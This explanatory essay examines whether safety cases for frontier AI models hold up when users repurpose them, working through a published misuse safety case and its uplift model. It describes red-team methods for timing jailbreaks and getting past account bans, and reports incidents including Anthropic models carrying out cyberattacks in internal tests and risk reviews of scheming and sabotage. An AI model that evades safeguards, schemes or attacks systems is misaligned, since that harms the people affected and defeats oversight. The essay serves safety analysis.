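# Can a safety case for a frontier AI model survive users repurposing it for unanticipated uses?

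## What a safety case is, and what it assumes about use

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to open a plant or release a product. A reviewer checks the argument, and the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then use it to decide. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations have used safety cases for decades.

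AI companies and government researchers have begun to borrow the method for frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. The method suits a nuclear plant, which does one job on one site, better than it suits a frontier model, whose users choose what it does. People connect the model to other software and leave it to carry out long tasks, find wordings that get round its refusals, retrain it on their own data, or come to rely on it for decisions that its developer never had in mind. Repurposing here means putting a model to a use, or into a system, that the developer's analysis did not cover, with or without bad intent. Whether a safety case still holds after repurposing depends first on what it assumes about use.

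### The parts of a safety case

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that their equipment was safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases grew out of this criticism. Under a safety case, the company must instead argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

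*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to AI and divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments break the claim that the system meets those objectives, often called the top claim, into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the smaller claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds.

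To show how the parts fit together, Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model. Anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 10⁻⁷. The developer argues that the model stays below a set of capability "red lines", and supports this with evaluations, expert consultation, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how far the model's abilities might grow after release. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

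That threshold, a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or one in ten million, leaves little room for uses nobody analysed. If 100 million people use the model, the average user can add no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to the risk. Now suppose that one user in a million, or 100 people, finds a use outside the analysis, and that each has a one in 100 million chance per year of causing such an event. Together they add 100 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit, even if everyone else's use adds no risk. The user numbers are invented, but any widely released model has the same problem. Developers also can't measure probabilities this small directly, and Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad qualitative objectives or proxies such as capability thresholds.

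The sketch does leave room for change. The developer adds a year's worth of expected gains from better prompting and better scaffolds to the abilities measured in testing. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The developer also allows for additional training, which the sketch puts at over 10% of the computing used in the original training run. For the imaginary model, which took 10²⁶ operations to train, that is more than 10²⁵. Once developments exceed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

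Buffers of this kind create a safety margin between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit, to absorb error and change. Both measure only growth in what the model can do, so they don't cover changes in what people want from it. For example, a million new users could start asking a chatbot about their symptoms without any scaffold or retraining.

That kind of change belongs under scope. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer specify which changes to the system or its deployment the case already covers and which require an update. The developer would also state how long the case is valid, what it assumes (for instance, that a safeguard resists attempts to get round it), and which uses it excludes, such as medical diagnosis. They add in a footnote that the developer may also need to show how it will prevent excluded uses. This matters because people who want a diagnosis will ask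 for one even if the scope section excludes it.

### Hazard analysis and the assessed envelope

A safety case rests on a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Safety engineers identify hazards and the events that could follow from them, then assess, control, and monitor each risk. They also decide what level of risk is acceptable and document their findings for use in the safety case's argument. If they miss a hazard, they won't design a control or run a test for it, and the finished argument can look complete without addressing it.

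The assessed envelope is the range of users, uses, tools and modifications that this search covers. For some machines, it is clearly defined. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose "operational design domain" specifies such things as road layout, speed limits and weather. The maker only has to show that the car is safe within that domain. It can also build the limits into the car, which can measure its own speed and position, detect heavy rain, and pull over or hand back control when it leaves the domain.

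McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. Safety work on frontier AI is mostly "upstream" and deals with questions that aren't specific to one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or tell someone how to make a bomb. A chat model has nothing comparable to a rain sensor for detecting its context of use. A request may show what the user wants written, but it seldom shows who the user is or where the answer will end up.

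A developer can fix the operational context, meaning who can reach the model, by what route, and with what tools and safeguards. The envelope for a released chat model therefore tends to be defined by access rather than use. Within that envelope, Buhl and colleagues concede, it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one. Developers instead group scenarios and ask what is the worst outcome that a model with given abilities could contribute to. This grouping is an assumption, and sometimes an explicit one. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses catastrophic risk in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report's section on misalignment (the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions) rests on eight claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

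### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and unforeseeable use

Uses can be sorted by what a developer could have known. Intended use is what the developer offers the model for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside that purpose, but a developer could have predicted it from ordinary human behaviour. Unforeseeable use is use that nobody could reasonably have predicted with the information available when the developer made its assessment.

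Whether a use lies inside the assessed envelope depends on what the developer examined, not on whether the use was foreseeable. The safety case covers a foreseeable misuse if the developer analysed it thoroughly, but if the developer never looked at it, the hazard analysis is at fault. When a use is unforeseeable, there may be no fault, and the only protection is a claim broad enough to cover the use by accident or a safety margin wide enough to absorb it.

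Homework help can be either an intended use or a foreseeable misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in their March 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil, *AI safety is not a model property*. A student who pastes in a question and asks for an answer with an explanation is using the model as the developer intended if they are revising, but is cheating if a teacher is going to mark the answer. The request and the reply can be identical in both cases, so no rule about content will distinguish them.

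Telling foreseeable uses from unforeseeable ones is harder, as another example from the same essay shows. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every request for false information. A propagandist can still ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. Propagandists have always selected their facts, which suggests the developer could have predicted this use. But a hazard analysis that starts from "the model says something false" would miss it, and a request for a news summary looks ordinary. After the research appeared, a developer could hardly claim not to know about the risk. A use can therefore become foreseeable after release without any change to the model, and it can become negligent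 to keep relying on a safety case that was diligently prepared at the time of release.

### Whether safety can belong to a model

Narayanan and Kapoor draw the much wider conclusion from examples like these that whether an output does harm depends on what someone does with it. A person with bad intentions can hide the intended use from the model, which then cannot distinguish the harmful request from the harmless one. Its developer can only have it refuse both or answer both. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be a plain message about a deadline. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

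They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so ensuring that a model never helped an attacker would require it to refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also think that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, cannot settle whether a model is open to misuse, because every model is. They would use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

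The essay allows for exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model can sensibly refuse to produce it. The essay also says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

A safety case concerns a system in a context, never a model alone, so this argument does not target it directly. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that one must specify a context before asking a safety question, and the scope section of a safety case does that. The disagreement is about how wide the context may be. Buhl and colleagues use "operational context" broadly and write that a frontier safety case need not stick to one use. They expect that the relevant context will often be a widespread release in which many people use the system in open-ended ways, and that its key elements are who has access and how. In effect, they reply to the essay that a developer can make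 a case for open-ended use if it sets bounds on access.

Bounding access might support a safety case in two ways. The developer may show that the model could not contribute much to a catastrophe in anyone's hands, in which case the user's hidden purpose does not matter. Or the developer may collect some of the context that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant this second possibility, and count it as a notable advantage of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. They say that staff can review the hundreds of requests an account has made and judge the pattern, and that the prospect of a ban or prosecution may deter some attackers. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, the developer cannot see how people use the model, so the safety case has to rest on the claim about capability.

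*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help to decide which. That seems right, but it leaves open where an argument bounded only by access will work. Such an argument is most likely to work for harms that are rare, enormous and difficult to bring about, because there are few routes to them and a developer can study each one. It is unlikely to work for phishing, cheating or misleading news, which require only ordinary competence at writing. Buhl and colleagues confine their paper to catastrophic risks, and say that safety cases may have to narrow to specific applications as models become more capable.

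The essay's argument that information about pathogens was readily available anyway, and that the hard steps were in the laboratory, was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of biological uplift (the extra risk a model adds over what people could already do without it) and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The essay's point about missing context still holds, and it matters more when a model can give more help.

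### The moment of deployment and the rest of the system's life

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), engineers and lawyers at the University of York, object to frontier safety cases on other grounds. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they accept that the method could suit frontier AI but think that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the substance. In established industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. In the AI literature, they argue, a safety case mostly serves to justify releasing a finished model. The developer runs tests, finds no unacceptable behaviour, and concludes that the model is safe to deploy.

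Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines, whose safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Manufacturers also test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but passing those tests is not enough to call an engine safe. Equivalent steps for AI might include changing the training data or methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or having managers weigh the dangers of a new architecture before anyone builds it. Without such steps during development, they warn, safety cases may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

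This criticism applies directly to repurposing, because a test that finds no problem is evidence about the uses the testers tried, with the tools and techniques available at the time. It is much weaker evidence about what users will attempt a year later. If a developer has removed a dangerous ability during training, its confidence depends less on guessing how users will behave, although further training by someone else might restore the ability.

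Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues do discuss the whole life cycle, though briefly. In their 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues call a safety case a living document and recommend that the developer track the figures its argument depends on after release. For example, a developer that estimated the share of harmful requests its model refuses should check the actual share in use. They also recommend deciding in advance what will trigger an update, such as a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) or a significant enhancement. The EU's AI Act can give this advice some force through legal duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice spells out.

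The remedy exists in theory, but it is weakest when repurposing is hard to detect. Although a fall in the refusal rate will appear in the figures, a gradual shift among users towards a new purpose that prompts no refusals will be missed unless somebody has thought to look for that shift.

### Inability and safeguards arguments

How much this matters depends on the kind of argument the developer makes. In an inability argument, the developer claims the model is safe because it cannot do the harm even if someone tries. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of the harm but claims that refusals, filters, monitoring and bans limit misuse. Buhl and colleagues call this second type a control argument. They list two more types, which rely on the model's trustworthiness or on the judgment of other AI systems, and say that researchers do not yet have well-established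 methods for supporting any type except inability arguments.

An inability argument assumes little about users. If a model cannot give meaningful help with a weapon, it doesn't matter who asks or how many people do. But what a model can do depends on how people run it, so the developer has to estimate what the best prompts, tools and further training could draw out of it. Someone with no ill intent can prove the claim wrong by building a better scaffold, which is why the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes buffers. The argument also covers only the capabilities that the hazard analysis identified as dangerous.

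Almost every step of a safeguards argument depends on how people use the model. The developer needs to know how many people will attempt the harm, how much effort they will put in, how soon they will find a jailbreak, how quickly staff will notice, and whether a banned user can open another account. A published example of a safety case against misuse estimates quantities of this kind. These quantities all describe human behaviour, and attackers have good reason to change theirs once they learn how the safeguards work. The argument also depends on how people access the model, because a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy that runs elsewhere.

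Inability is therefore the stronger argument for as long as it holds. Buhl and colleagues doubt that it will last, because improving models will eventually cross the thresholds. Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, suggest how far the argument has already weakened. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supported the company's view that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 models was low, partly because those models had limited capabilities. Anthropic had also specified which future models its assessment would apply to.

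A year later METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) and again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. Its main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it required no redactions.

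Here the danger comes from the model's own conduct rather than a user's, but the argument has the same structure. Anthropic had made both kinds of claim. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably mitigate the harm if a model was misaligned. For use by outside customers, it argued that catastrophic harm was unlikely compared with use inside the company, and only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The reviewers accepted the conclusion but relied mostly on the claim about capability, which becomes weaker with each new model.

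METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on extensive private data to assess another part of the same report, on the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Once a model crosses such a threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is far from having dangerous capabilities, and has to argue from safeguards and assumptions about use.

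### Three ways for a safety case to survive

A safety case can survive a change in use in three senses. In the first, it survives as written because all its claims and assumptions remain true under the new use. For example, if a safety case argues that a model cannot help with weapons, that argument still holds when people start using the model to write wedding speeches.

A safety case survives on its margin if some claim in its argument has become false but its top claim is still true. For example, suppose the limit is again 10⁻⁷ a year and the developer estimated the risk at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If a new scaffold triples the risk to 6 × 10⁻⁸, the estimate is wrong, but the top claim is still true because the risk is below the limit. If the scaffold multiplies the risk by ten, to 2 × 10⁻⁷, the top claim is false.

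An outside observer would find it hard to tell this kind of survival from luck. A model with a yearly risk of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the limit, would still have a 99.99% chance of avoiding the catastrophe in any given year. An uneventful year is therefore very weak evidence that the margin was wide enough, so one has to check the individual claims instead.

Finally, a safety case survives by revision if use has undermined the argument but the developer notices and repairs it before the kind of harm covered by the top claim occurs. Lesser incidents often prompt the revision. The repair may be a new safeguard, narrower access or a fresh analysis. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low" in February 2026 and as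 "low" in August. The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. No catastrophe had occurred, and Anthropic was more candid in the new rating than in the old one. But a developer can also preserve a safety case by weakening its top claim with each revision, which does not by itself reduce the risk.

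## A published safety case against misuse, and where repurposing breaks it

You can check whether a safety case has survived a new use only if its claims are written out, so that you can go through them one by one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such claims for an imaginary developer that offers an AI assistant through an API. The team came from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two other institutions.

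In the example, tests have already shown that the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore can't use an inability argument and has to argue instead that its safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a short introduction to the paper, presents the example as one possible way to use safeguard tests in decisions about release.

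The example covers only misuse by novices. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count only efforts that take the novice more than two weeks as misuse attempts. They don't specify the harm, but in a few passages they mention novices developing pathogens, and the timescales suit a slow project of that kind.

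### The claims

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount to the expected harm from a class of risks called X. Three claims support it, and the second has several layers below it. In simplified wording, they are:

- C1: The assistant can add to the risk in class X only by helping novices along one pathway, Y.
- C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk through pathway Y stays below the threshold.
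  - C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
  - C2.2: The developer's evaluations put a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead.
    - C2.2.1: The main red-team evaluation does not overrate the safeguards. This requires realistic test requests (C2.2.1.2), safeguards no stronger than those in real use (C2.2.1.3), testers more skilled than novices (C2.2.1.4), and a model that behaves in the test as it does in real use (C2.2.1.5).
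    - C2.2.2: The separate tests of other safeguards, such as account bans, are just as cautious.
    - C2.2.3: The calculation of current risk does not come out too low.
    - C2.2.4: Neither does the calculation of the risk that would follow if the safeguards suddenly failed.
  - C2.3: The resulting estimate for one month ahead is below the threshold.
- C3: The safeguards stay in place, and keep working, for as long as people can use the assistant.

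Much depends on C1, because it lets the developer study one pathway in detail and set aside the rest of class X. The evidence for C1 is an expert assessment of the assistant's capability tests. Expert assessment is also the only evidence for C2.2.1.2, C2.2.3 and C2.2.4. Feakins and colleagues criticise a different AI safety case, about cyberattacks, for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument connecting them, and the same objection applies here. A reviewer needs to know which other pathways the experts considered and why they dismissed them. Otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether the conclusion that only one pathway matters still holds when people start using the assistant differently.

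### How long it takes to get past the safeguards

The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, which are separate models that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Users must prove their identity to open an account. The developer suspends and then bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to resist new jailbreaks.

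To test this, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the stages of pathway Y. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they have got the assistant to fulfil after a given time spent trying to evade the safeguards. The developer combines the curves into one trend and extends it beyond the period of the test.

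The test is designed to be harder on the safeguards than real misuse should be. Testers can buy jailbreaks on black markets, word requests however they like, and start with the easiest ones, whereas a novice needs particular answers in a particular order. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them for success, and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. Testers may not own shares in the company, because they would gain from a quick release.

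The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. In the main test, they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time for each ban. A second red team estimates this penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot try. Suppose a tester spends 20 days finding ways past the filters and would have lost ten accounts, each of which takes 4 days to replace. The developer would record 20 + 10 × 4 = 60 days of evasion.

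The closest real counterpart is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

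Progress since then has been uneven. According to the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it reports that the time needed is growing only for certain models and kinds of request. So a developer can't assume that the time measured for one set of requests will apply to another.

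### From evasion time to expected harm

The red team's results show how long evasion takes, but not whether that is long enough to make novices fail or give up. Clymer and colleagues answer this second question with a calculation they call an uplift model. It compares the risk with the safeguarded assistant to the risk in a world where the developer never released it:

U = R(post) − R(none)

U is the uplift, R(post) is the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant, and R(none) is the yearly risk without any assistant. The two risks have the same form:

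R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt, for example in deaths.
- t is the time a novice puts into an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how likely novices are to invest each amount of time.
- p_none(t) is the chance of success after time t without the assistant, and p_post(t) is the chance with the safeguarded assistant.

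Each integral runs over all t from zero upwards and gives the average chance of success for one attempt. The paper's formula for R(none) mistakenly uses p_pre, the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards, instead of p_none. In this model safeguards can only slow a novice down, so R(post) can never be higher than the risk from an unguarded assistant. With the printed formula, the subtraction would therefore never give a positive number, and every assistant would pass.

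The remaining step is to work out p_post from the red team's results, which the paper's fourth equation does:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

r is the number of requests the novice has fulfilled so far, and Q is the number they would make per day if the assistant had no safeguards, so r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards. E(r) is the total time the novice spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered. It is a random variable because some people find a jailbreak sooner than others. In the equation, safeguards delay the novice by E(r) but do not change what the novice eventually gets. The novice reaches the same chance of success they would have had after r/Q days with an unguarded assistant, but E(r) days later.

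In an example with invented numbers, a novice needs answers to 40 requests and makes 2 a day, which would take 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce the average chance of success because some novices give up before day 80.

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success would kill 1,000 people, and the average chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant and 0.3% with the safeguarded one. Then:

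R(none) = 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 deaths a year

R(post) = 10 × 1,000 × 0.003 = 30 deaths a year

U = 30 − 10 = 20 deaths a year

If the threshold is 25 deaths a year, the assistant passes with a safety margin of 5.

That margin is small compared with the likely error. If the true chance of success with the assistant were 0.35%, the uplift would already be 25. Measuring such a difference directly is not feasible, since even 10,000 trial attempts would leave a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Researchers have only begun to measure uplift in people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which volunteers without laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, some with an AI system and the internet and others with the internet alone. It notes that few public studies of this kind exist. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues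 (2026) want such comparisons with human users to become standard practice in AI safety.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it will usually be more useful than no model. Their remedy is to make each input pessimistic, although they warn that a developer who overdoes this will keep raising false alarms. In its 2025 report, Anthropic chose not to put a number on the risk because it saw no solid statistics to base one on. That was candid, but it means nobody can say how much margin the real safeguards had.

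### Which kinds of repurposing break which claims

Suppose people discover a second route to the same class of harm, which the experts never analysed, and it adds 15 deaths a year. The total uplift rises from 20 to 35, above the threshold of 25, so C1 and the top claim are both false. Yet none of the developer's measurements has changed. Testers still need 60 days to get past the safeguards on pathway Y, a banned user still needs 4 days to open a new account, and the estimated uplift is still 20. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, because the testers work from requests about pathway Y.

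If the second route had added only 3 deaths a year, the total would have been 23. C1 would still have been false, but the safety case would have survived because of its margin. The developer's figures would have been the same in both situations.

Clymer and colleagues word C1 in two ways, and the argument needs the stricter wording. In their summary, they state that the assistant cannot pose risks in class X except by helping novices along pathway Y. In the full version, they make the weaker claim that pathway Y is the only way the assistant could push risk above the threshold. A reviewer could accept the weaker version in this example, because the new route adds only 15 deaths, too few to cross the threshold alone. They could also accept C2, because pathway Y adds only 20. Both claims would be true, but the top claim would be false because the two routes together cross the threshold.

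Another way to close this gap is to add up the harm from all known routes before comparing it with a limit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each route, they estimate the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, then add up the differences across routes. Their figures are illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold for biological weapons. A sum also includes only the routes someone has thought of. To find others, the developer has to look at what people do with the assistant, for example with Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by topic.

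A new use can also bring in more people. The uplift model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long each attempt takes. In the example, two more attempts a year would raise expected deaths to 12 × 1,000 × 0.003 = 36. That is 26 more than the 10 expected without the assistant, which exceeds the threshold. This would falsify C2.2.3, the claim that the calculation doesn't underestimate the risk.

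The assumption looks wrong, at least for cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack, using estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts. They let AI change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. All four factors contributed to the added risk, and none dominated across the nine models. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are too uncertain to rely on the exact numbers. But a developer who assumes that three of the four factors stay fixed needs a reason to think so for the harm in question.

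Repurposing can also happen within pathway Y. C2.2.1.2 requires the test requests to represent what novices would ask. If the experts wrote mostly factual questions, but novices start sending photographs of failed experiments and asking what went wrong, the testers have measured evasion on the wrong requests. If evasion took only 20 days for the new requests instead of 60, a novice would reach the same chance of success on day 40, long before many would have given up. Anthropic similarly noted about its own results that some questions are easier to get past the classifiers than others.

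Clymer and colleagues take some precautions against this. Testers may disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, and the mix of requests should match what a malicious user would send at each stage. The real requests may be too dangerous to show to testers, so the developer may have to use milder substitutes. It must then show that it has trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on the substitutes as on the real requests. Clymer and colleagues also concede that a representative set of requests is hard to write when a class of risks contains many routes to harm.

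Claim C2.2.1.3, that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in real use, is vulnerable to what customers build. As evidence for the claim, the imaginary developer states that the only difference is that in the test it patches jailbreaks after every three fulfilled requests as well as every 24 hours. It does this because a tester with a new jailbreak could otherwise get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the next daily update, while experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. The comparison is reasonable for the developer's own service, but a company that builds a product on the API may sign up users without checking who they are. A ban would then either cut off the whole company or miss the person responsible, and the 4 days per lost account would no longer apply.

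Real developers also make exceptions to their safeguards. Anthropic lets some business customers use its models without the real-time classifiers, after manually checking the organisation and its security. It considers misuse of these exemptions unlikely. Its 2025 report also provides for a review before Anthropic offers an existing model in a new kind of product, or offers a new form of access, such as fine-tuning, that could make safeguards harder to enforce. This review can cover Anthropic's own changes, but not everything customers might do with access they already have.

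In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) took the role of a customer, RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. Barrett and colleagues asked whether the company could reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its own internal use of the model. That case addressed scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users, rather than misuse.

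The safety case didn't transfer to RobotCorp, partly because Google DeepMind had assumed that its own staff and systems would oversee the model, and RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight. The two companies also meant different things by "safe". Barrett and colleagues took the original case to rule out harm above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The original case had unresolved weaknesses as well. RobotCorp had to start designing its own controls, and the team recommended only that the company invest in developing them, not that it deploy the agent. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what customers must do to meet them, as suppliers of parts for cars and railways already do. For C2.2.1.3, that would mean telling each customer which safeguards the red team tested and which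 of them the customer has to reproduce.

Turning the assistant into an agent would weaken C2.2.1.5, the claim that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Part of the evidence for it is that real use differs little from the test and that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. Both may be true of a chatbot that answers questions, but it isn't safe to assume either once a customer has given the model tools and left it to work alone for hours.

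Removing the safeguards is the most drastic change, and it falsifies C3. Evasion time drops to zero, and p_post equals p_pre. If novices with an unguarded assistant had an average 0.8% chance of success (another invented figure), the yearly risk would be 80 deaths and the uplift 70. The evidence for C3 is the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

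That judgement is plausible only while the model stays on the developer's servers, so it doesn't hold for an open-weight model or a stolen copy. Anterola and colleagues account for differences in access by multiplying the estimated harm by a factor, which they set at 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open-weight models. C2.1 fails along with C3, because the developer can't correct copies it doesn't control.

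### Why one month may be enough to respond

While the model stays under its control, the developer follows three policies, which cover use after release as well as the decision to release. First, it releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. Second, it keeps the red team working for as long as people can use the assistant, and the team searches the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as real users would. Third, if the tests indicate that the risk will cross the threshold, the developer fixes the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

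Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random dates and make slow progress against the safeguards. Then a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. Each novice keeps the progress already made and continues at the speed an unguarded assistant would allow. Clymer and colleagues repeated the simulation many times to calculate how the yearly rate of harm changes after the jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

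The invented figures from the earlier example show where the delay comes from. If the 60 days of evasion are spread evenly over 40 requests, a novice gets one answer every two days. Someone who is on day 40 when the jailbreak appears has 20 answers and can get the other 20 in ten days, finishing on day 50 instead of day 80. Someone who starts on the day of the jailbreak needs 20 days to get all 40. The risk therefore rises gradually, as more people complete more of their project before giving up.

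A delay of three months makes a one-month response sufficient only if the developer notices the jailbreak within two months, because the three months begin when the jailbreak appears and the one month begins when the developer identifies the problem. The developer must also identify the problem while the risk is still rising towards the threshold, as in the summary of the safety case. The full version of C2.1 refers instead to identifying risk already above the threshold, and by then the top claim would be false.

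Anthropic's 2025 report sets a similar limit. Anthropic commits to investigating and acting within 30 days if it learns of a change that could seriously weaken its argument. It expected to fix many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but thought that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10–20% of days.

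A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret is harder to deal with, because the developer may not learn of it for a long time. A famous jailbreak might lead many more people to make an attempt, but the simulation assumes that this number stays the same. Anthropic has published a draft scale that rates how serious a jailbreak is by how easy it is to discover, how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone can turn it into a working attack. It published the scale after withdrawing its Claude Fable 5 model over a jailbreak and then releasing it again.

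Even quick detection isn't enough for fast harms. Clymer and colleagues say a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak could let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. They leave such threats as an open problem, and they also consider their kind of safety case hard to justify for harms that require only a few requests.

Cyberattacks may increasingly belong in this category. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model completed the attack before 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced that April, did so in six out of ten attempts. An attacker who can hand the whole job to a model doesn't need weeks of questions and answers, so a developer can't count on having that long to react.

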